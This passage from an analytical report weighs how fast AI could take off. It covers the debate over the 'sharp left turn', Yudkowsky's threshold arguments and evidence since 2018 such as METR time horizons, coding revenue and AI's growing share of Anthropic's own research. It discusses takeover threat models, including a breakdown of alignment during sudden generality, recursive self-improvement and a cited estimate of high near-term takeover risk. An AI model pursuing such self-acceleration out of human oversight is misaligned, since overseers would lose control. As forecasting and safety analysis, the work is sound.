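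Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible by two other routes. AI could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. Or AI could seek out new training data, for example by running its own biology experiments in a rapid cycle. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

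### Replies to Pope

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope's two routes are very similar to culture. Working out how to teach other people resembles an AI working out how to train AIs, and people who write a textbook for their children are producing training data. If these mechanisms produced the human leap, AI may be about to repeat them.

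Mowshowitz also questioned whether the gain would be small. An AI able to do a human researcher's job could run at computer speed in many copies, which might speed up research by orders of magnitude. AI may well take over research one task at a time, but he thought the process would last a few years at most, which he called "a sharp enough left turn". Farming societies lasted millennia, industrial ones centuries and the information age decades, so a period of years would continue the pattern.

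In this report's terms, he was describing a very fast takeoff that could still be continuous. Pope made a similar distinction in the comments on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, saying that a sharp left turn involves not only a fast takeoff but also sudden generality and a breakdown of alignment. The two agree more about speed than their exchange suggests, and disagree mainly about whether the human case is evidence of anything.

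Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that civilization had instead developed in steady steps over millions of years. He argues that anyone who saw this would surely worry less about a leap in AI, so seeing the opposite should make them worry more. Pope considers that imagined world close to impossible. He argues from Bayes' rule that the human leap supports Soares's view only if it would have been unlikely without some general tendency for intelligence to leap. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, because evolution was wasting so much learning, so observing it can't favour either view.

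Pope's logic is sound, but "almost certain" is a strong claim about a poorly understood event. Another critic pointed out that besides genes, animals pass things on through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If passing on more of what brains learn was so valuable, it is odd that the ability took so long to evolve. Perhaps apes could already transmit plenty but lacked something worth transmitting, such as a particular early invention. If so, a small discovery could produce a sudden gain. A reader defended Pope, replying that animals may pass on knowledge but rarely improve it from one generation to the next. The chimpanzee evidence mostly supports this defence, but the defence moves the bottleneck from transmission to accumulation, and Pope's calculation doesn't explain what makes accumulation start.

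Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, makes that gap his main objection. He says progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's argument covers the first requirement, where language models already resemble humans, but Byrnes thinks the leap comes from having all three. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

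AI can make a similar gain where a computer can check the answers. A chess program can determine who won, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a formal proof is correct. But no such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business, and humans have made at least some progress in those fields by judgement. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models could judge ideas to some extent but couldn't keep the results, except within a single conversation or through further training by their developers. He thought an AI capable of this kind of open-ended learning could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

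He had raised this possibility in 2023 in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. To show how much it matters, he asked readers to compare two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. In one, you read randomly chosen papers and must spend exactly one second on each word. In the other, you can reread, follow promising leads and stop to think. Everyone would learn more the second way, but language models do most of their learning the first way.

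Another commenter agreed that current training is very inefficient, but saw no reason for self-directed learning to arrive more suddenly than other improvements. Researchers already had poor versions of it, and they weren't working harder on it because ordinary text was still an easier source of progress. The first good version would therefore have to compete with a mature method, which makes a jump less likely. This seems right if self-directed learning improves gradually. Byrnes's counterexample is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play within days and was one of the first systems of its type to work.

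### How far humans are past the threshold

Yudkowsky had already considered the one-time-gain argument in 2013. He wrote that humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so judging by the Moon landing may overstate how much better a single human brain is than a chimpanzee's. If accumulating knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, nobody should expect the same gain from crossing it again. He replied that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. They pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy themselves and transfer complete skills exactly.

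He then gave the best counterargument he could think of to his own reply, that the first 1% of sharing may be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand minds that share 1% of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand that share all of it might still lose to a hundred million that share 1%. He noted that this depends on the details of the assumptions, but gave no formula.

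A simple model produces all of his results. In it, each mind does one unit of thinking and can also use a share *s* of everyone else's, so each mind in a group of *N* has 1 + *s*(*N* − 1) units to draw on.

| Number of minds | Share of thinking passed on | Units available to each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | About 1 million |
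| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

For a hundred million minds, going from no sharing to 1% sharing multiplies the total by about a million, and going from 1% to perfect sharing multiplies it by only another hundred. The thousand perfect sharers end up with a thousandth as much as the 1% sharers because there are so few of them. About a million perfect sharers would match the 1% sharers, as would a thousand that each thought a thousand times as fast. AI companies can make copies and buy faster chips, so the result depends mostly on assuming that the group is small and slow.

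The formula also leaves out how shared thinking accumulates over time. Suppose each group adds its shared thinking to a common stock every round, but the hundred million lose 99% of their stock between rounds. They add a million units a round, and their stock never exceeds about 1.01 million. The thousand perfect sharers add only 1,000 units a round but lose nothing, so they pass the larger group after about 1,010 rounds, or less than three years if a round lasts a day. But people with books keep far more than 1%. If they keep 99.9%, their stock can reach a billion units, and the perfect sharers need about 2,700 years to pass it.

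Yudkowsky offered two reasons to doubt that the first 1% matters most. First, impurities that absorb neutrons can prevent a chain reaction in a uranium pile, and removing only a few of them may achieve little. Second, the printing press, followed by the Industrial Revolution, seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, although people had crossed the threshold long before. The second reason is more persuasive because it suggests that better ways to share knowledge can keep bringing gains, though it is hard to know how much printing contributed to the Industrial Revolution.

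In a similar argument, the one-time gain is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no superintelligence is possible. This resembles the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky found this argument much weaker than the one from communication. He noted that some people never understand linear algebra. With endless paper and patience, one of them could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, but still wouldn't understand the subject. Yudkowsky would therefore place humans below any real threshold of generality, or barely over it.

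He accepted that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He was willing to believe that hominins had crossed important thresholds, but he very much doubted that they had crossed them all, because people plainly cannot do useful things such as add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own code. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human culture is close to the limit, but a weaker argument for a jump. In the formula above, raising the share from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the result, so if AIs get better at sharing gradually, their power will also grow gradually.

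### Accumulation among AI systems

For years, copies of an AI model have shared what they learn almost perfectly during training. Developers run many copies on different pieces of text, combine the changes calculated from each copy's text, and give every copy the same updated parameters. But once people start using the finished model, its copies no longer pool what they learn in this way. Developers can average the parameters of two related models that have learned different skills, but the result doesn't reliably have both. Yudkowsky was right that AIs can duplicate a whole mind exactly, but exchanging individual skills is still much harder.

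Teams of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, mostly share text instead. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested how much this helps when agents try to improve the training of a small language model. When the researchers cut off all contact between six agents, five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments, and about a third of the budget went on duplicated work. The agents later found different improvements but couldn't combine them, and their best result stayed about 0.006 worse than the full team's on a measure of error that had started at 0.998. The researchers had also reduced the number of agents, so isolation may not explain the whole difference. The duplication is still a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison, which counts a thousand copies as a thousand separate contributors, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

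Sharing everything forever may not be ideal either. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), good ideas spread quickly through a team of four communicating agents, but the team that did best also used a method for forgetting. That team beat strong groups of parallel agents by an average of 10% across four tasks, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the one humans got from culture.

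Shared memory that outlasts a project looks more like culture. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), most AI discovery systems still work alone, and other agents seldom reuse their results. The paper introduces EinsteinArena, a platform where any agent can build on earlier solutions, failed attempts and partial insights. *Agora* (2026) does something similar with Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Such platforms had many predecessors. In 2023, researchers were coordinating agents through role play and scripted conversations. By 2025, Google's AI co-scientist had a persistent memory, and AgentRxiv let automated laboratories upload papers for one another to read. If this is the beginning of a separate AI culture, it has arrived in small steps, and people can read and copy most of it.

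Some experiments suggest that AI agents already have what they need to accumulate knowledge. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them to agents that couldn't have constructed them alone. The Zambian chimpanzees did something similar with the peanut box, except that the AI agents also came up with the invention themselves. But passing on an invention once doesn't show that agents can keep improving it over many generations. *TerraLingua* (2026) found that scale, intelligence and creativity weren't enough for culture to accumulate in a simulated society. The agents also needed pressure from their environment, limits on their thinking, and lasting artefacts that others could reuse.

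The content agents pass on can also get worse. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

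By 2015, researchers were training small neural networks to imitate the output of larger ones. In 2023 a Stanford team trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1, to improve smaller models. Such training passes on ability cheaply, but by itself it mostly helps weaker models catch up.

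To go further, someone has to separate a model's better answers from its worse ones. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes a procedure in which a model produces many answers, a grader picks the best, and developers train the next model on those. They can repeat this for as long as the grader's scores track real quality. That can be a very long time in chess and formal mathematics, but in most fields the scores eventually stop tracking quality and progress stops. Gains can therefore accumulate from model to model, most strongly in the fields where answers are easiest to check. Mowshowitz added that each new model may inherit the grader's mistakes and make them worse.

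Learning during deployment is the closest remaining parallel to the bottleneck that Pope described. A model may work out something new in one conversation and retain nothing of it in the next, much as an animal's discoveries are lost when it dies. Developers have been reducing this loss gradually. In 2024, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT keep notes about its users between conversations. *Epi* (2026) presents a research agent that organizes its memory across many sessions and returns to earlier work when a new finding makes it useful. The agent has produced 120 record-setting mathematical results, all constructions or numerical bounds that others can check.

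These memories are stored outside the model, which has to read them again each time. Byrnes thinks that changing the model's parameters allows deeper learning, just as nobody could come to understand chemistry by reading even the best text for ten minutes. A method that let millions of deployed copies learn this way and pool the results would be the closest equivalent to a second invention of culture. It could bring a large gain, but there is probably far less unused learning to capture than there was in evolution. If a company uses as much computing to run a model as to train it, capturing everything learned while the model runs would double the computing that contributes to learning, which is far less than a billionfold increase. Lessons from real tasks might improve the model much more than their share of the computing would suggest, but nobody has measured how much more.

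## What AI progress since 2018 shows about the comparison

Christiano published his reply to the chimpanzee argument in February 2018, a year before GPT-2. The nearly nine years of AI progress since then give some idea of which reading of the human leap fits AI better.

### What to expect before superhuman AI

If Christiano is right, AI should be useful well before it matches human researchers, and each generation should be worth more than the last. In the 2021 log he predicted that AI's value would rise gradually in many industries, investment would grow rapidly, and AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He also predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

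If the hominins are the better guide, AI might have little effect until it crosses a threshold, and an enormous effect soon afterwards. But Yudkowsky's version, in which one small change opens many domains, allows for useful AI before that change. He told Christiano that he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without reaching the core of generality. He could imagine self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a $100 billion industry in AI companions by then.

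Popular chatbots, better coding tools and normal economic growth fit both gradual and discontinuous takeoff. It is more informative to ask whether the best systems pull far ahead of the earlier trend, how much money weaker systems earn before stronger ones arrive, and whether AI speeds up AI research before it can do that research alone.

### Task length and test scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. Speeding up a tool for testing stock trades, for instance, took about eight hours. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also calculates a stricter version for 80% success.

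| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Between 2019 and 2024, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Later models are harder to measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that METR's error bars are wide and that METR doesn't have enough sufficiently hard tasks.

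The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score in June 2026 was Claude Fable 5's 162. On a later version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Globaia. That version also lowered GPT-4's score from 126 to 122, so scores from the two versions aren't exactly comparable.

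Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of slope was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of them. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the one for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

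AI progress since 2018 has included some jumps. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than the best model of three months earlier, which put it about ten months ahead of the old trend. GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump. It scored 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months after GPT-4, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the old rate. No rival beat GPT-4 for almost a year. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a combination of roughly fifteen tests.

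These are real breaks, though none of them would count as a jump under AI Impacts' ten-year standard. They are still small next to the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, and competitors soon caught up with the earlier ones. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that by March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the comparisons.

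### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake. It then has an even chance of finishing a 34-hour task. At 99% it has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task, and at 99.5% a 138-hour one. Each step doubles the task length, even though the second adds only half as many percentage points of hourly reliability as the first. A customer who has only 100-hour jobs and needs even odds of success would find the AI worthless at 99% and useful at 99.5%.

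METR's own figures give different pictures of the same models' progress depending on whether one looks at the 50% or the 80% horizon. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by 82% and the 80% horizon by only 27%. *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% graph as looking like stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope.

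Epoch's index is inconclusive, because calling 14 points a year faster than 6 assumes that a point represents as much progress at 150 as at 130. The index may also overstate how fast general ability is growing if developers are training for what they can easily score. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train for it. Epoch's fourth measure, which allowed models five attempts at unusual machine learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

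### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky's diagram of intelligence, which places a village idiot almost next to Einstein, suggests that AI should pass through the human range very quickly. Christiano expected AI to pass through it slowly on many tasks. How quickly AI passes through the human range depends on the field.

| Field | Ordinary human level | Level of the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
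| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack VI plays in amateur tournaments | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 30 years |
| Go | Mid-1980s: programs play like beginners | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | About 30 years |
| Programming contests | 2022: AlphaCode matches a typical entrant | 2025: OpenAI's system outscores every team at the university world finals | Under 4 years |
| Mathematics | 2021: a version of GPT-3 does about as well as children on school word problems | 2026: AI systems get perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | About 5 years |

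The last result comes from AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

None of these crossings took days or weeks, even in mathematics, where AI went from a child's level to an Olympiad champion's. This counts against the most dramatic reading of Yudkowsky's drawing. But the recent crossings were six to ten times as fast as those in chess and Go, and one family of general models made both of them. The length of a crossing also depends heavily on where it starts. Go programs took about 30 years to complete the crossing from beginner level, but only four from the strong amateur level they had reached by 2012.

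AI also hasn't crossed the human range as a whole. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, something people do from infancy. A system that matches the best human contestants at mathematics but learns a new game badly has no obvious place on a line from chimpanzee to Einstein. On the gradual view, this unevenness is part of why AI could become useful so early, while on the discontinuous view, learning from experience is the kind of missing component that could make a sudden difference.

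### Coding tools and revenue

In 2021, soon after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, Christiano guessed that its revenue would climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as coding tools.

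If revenue had doubled every year from $10 million in 2021, it would have reached $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. Actual revenue was far higher. Anthropic says its coding agent Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. Growing from $10 million to $2.5 billion in four and a half years requires about a 3.4-fold increase each year, even without counting other coding products.

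So Christiano was badly wrong about the rate of progress, but he did better in predicting that it would be continuous. Programmers were paying for tools that completed a few lines in 2022, for chatbots that wrote whole functions in 2023, and for agents that worked through long tasks in 2025. Even the weak versions were useful, whereas a chimpanzee would be useless at metallurgy.

Revenue may still have passed a threshold. Epoch AI suggests that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents had reached a critical level around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. It compares this to GPT-3, which earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year before ChatGPT turned the technology into a mass product. Yet Opus 4.5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier and three points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. If Epoch's explanation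 is right, coding agents suddenly became much more useful even though measured ability rose at its normal pace.

Total AI revenue seems to be accelerating as well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration can come from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Growth in the total rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

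Willison (2026) cites *Financial Times* figures that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. OpenAI's had risen to about $50 billion by the end of November but had been roughly flat for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

The total allows a rough test of the two views. Suppose that under the gradual view, AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose that under the threshold view, explosive growth will begin when AI earns somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range contains six steps, and AI has now passed four of them, reaching $100 billion, without explosive growth. This had a one-in-three chance under the threshold view and was nearly certain under the gradual view, so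 the odds shift threefold towards the gradual view. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the gradual view would move to 75%.

Someone who, like Byrnes, expects superintelligence to come from a different algorithm can object to the second assumption. On that view, the revenue of language models is irrelevant to how superintelligence will arrive. That objection is reasonable, but anyone who also thinks AI won't transform the world before the new algorithm arrives is making a prediction about language models, and each tenfold step makes that prediction harder to defend.

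### AI's share of AI research

The most direct evidence is about AI that helps build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track this. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

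By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it led or collaborated on over 90% of it.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months could come from steady improvement. Suppose the difficulty of handing tasks over to AI follows a bell curve, and Claude's ability moves along that curve by the same distance every month. If Claude leads 1% of the work in February, its share could rise to 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26% over the next six months, then pass half in November. The share climbs quickly because many tasks are of middling difficulty. But a single leap when a new model arrived could also take the share from 1% to 26%, so the figures for February and August aren't enough to determine which happened.

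Research also speeds up less than one might expect from the change in share. If the 26% were a share of working time, and those tasks took no time, everything else would still take as long as before, so research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

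AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and progress in AI depends on computing power as well as researchers' output.

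METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on released and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

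METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Globaia quotes researchers who see "signs of life".

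This is close to but short of the milestone Christiano described in 2021, which was a doubling for the whole field. METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear answers. Still, as he predicted, AI that is mediocre at AI research has begun to accelerate it before any AI can do it alone. I would count this as the best evidence for his side if the 1.9 estimate holds up.

### The wider economy

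AI's effect on the economy as a whole is still small. World output has grown by about 3% a year over the past four years, or about 13% in total. Neither a four-year doubling nor a one-year doubling has happened, so Christiano's doubling test has no result yet.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output takes more than 16 years to double. Axios attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in the AI build-out. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive, so the growth rate is weak evidence of what AI can do.

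Employment figures in Britain and the US show little sign of AI's effects either, and Coast FM reports that job advertisements for software engineers are rising. Joel Becker of METR told the station that these statistics describe the economy of some months ago, and that much of AI's progress in software engineering is very recent.

Both sides would expect small totals at this stage. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth until the end. On the gradual view, AI is still too small a part of the economy to move the total. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of about $105 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. If it grew fivefold every year, it would reach about $500 billion after one year, $2.6 trillion after two and $13 trillion after three, around a tenth of today's world output. Output figures would start to help distinguish the two views only near the end of that period.

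### A threshold that may still be ahead

Someone who finds the chimpanzee comparison convincing can accept everything in this record and reply that AI hasn't crossed the threshold yet, just as *Homo erectus* made better tools than its ancestors without crossing it. In Yudkowsky's model of self-improvement, an AI just below the critical point achieves far less than one just above it, and AI that still needs people for the most important parts of research may be just below it. In that case, AI's weakness at learning from experience would matter more than its strength at mathematics.

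The main weakness of this reply is that nothing observed so far can refute it. Its defenders do have to concede that language models became broadly useful without the missing component. Each new ability the models gain leaves less for the component to add, unless it would let AI improve without human help.

Published scores may also leave out a company's most capable system. In April 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend of the company's earlier models, even though Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which was much more capable in cybersecurity. A graph of ordinary releases would have shown no jump. If a company kept its best system for its own research, outsiders might learn of a leap only after it had happened.

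METR's visit is the best check on this so far, and it found faster progress rather than a sudden jump. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

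On the whole, progress since 2018 looks more like what Christiano described than like the human leap. Systems well short of human researchers became useful, earned large sums and began to speed up their own development, and no developer's lead lasted long. But progress was faster and less steady than he expected, at least in coding.

A continuous takeoff could still be dangerous. In his Toronto lecture in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His example from 2021 shows how little time a smooth acceleration could leave to respond. In it, AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into the twelve months after the first one. The series contains no jump, though limits on chips, power and human review would probably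 interrupt it at some point.
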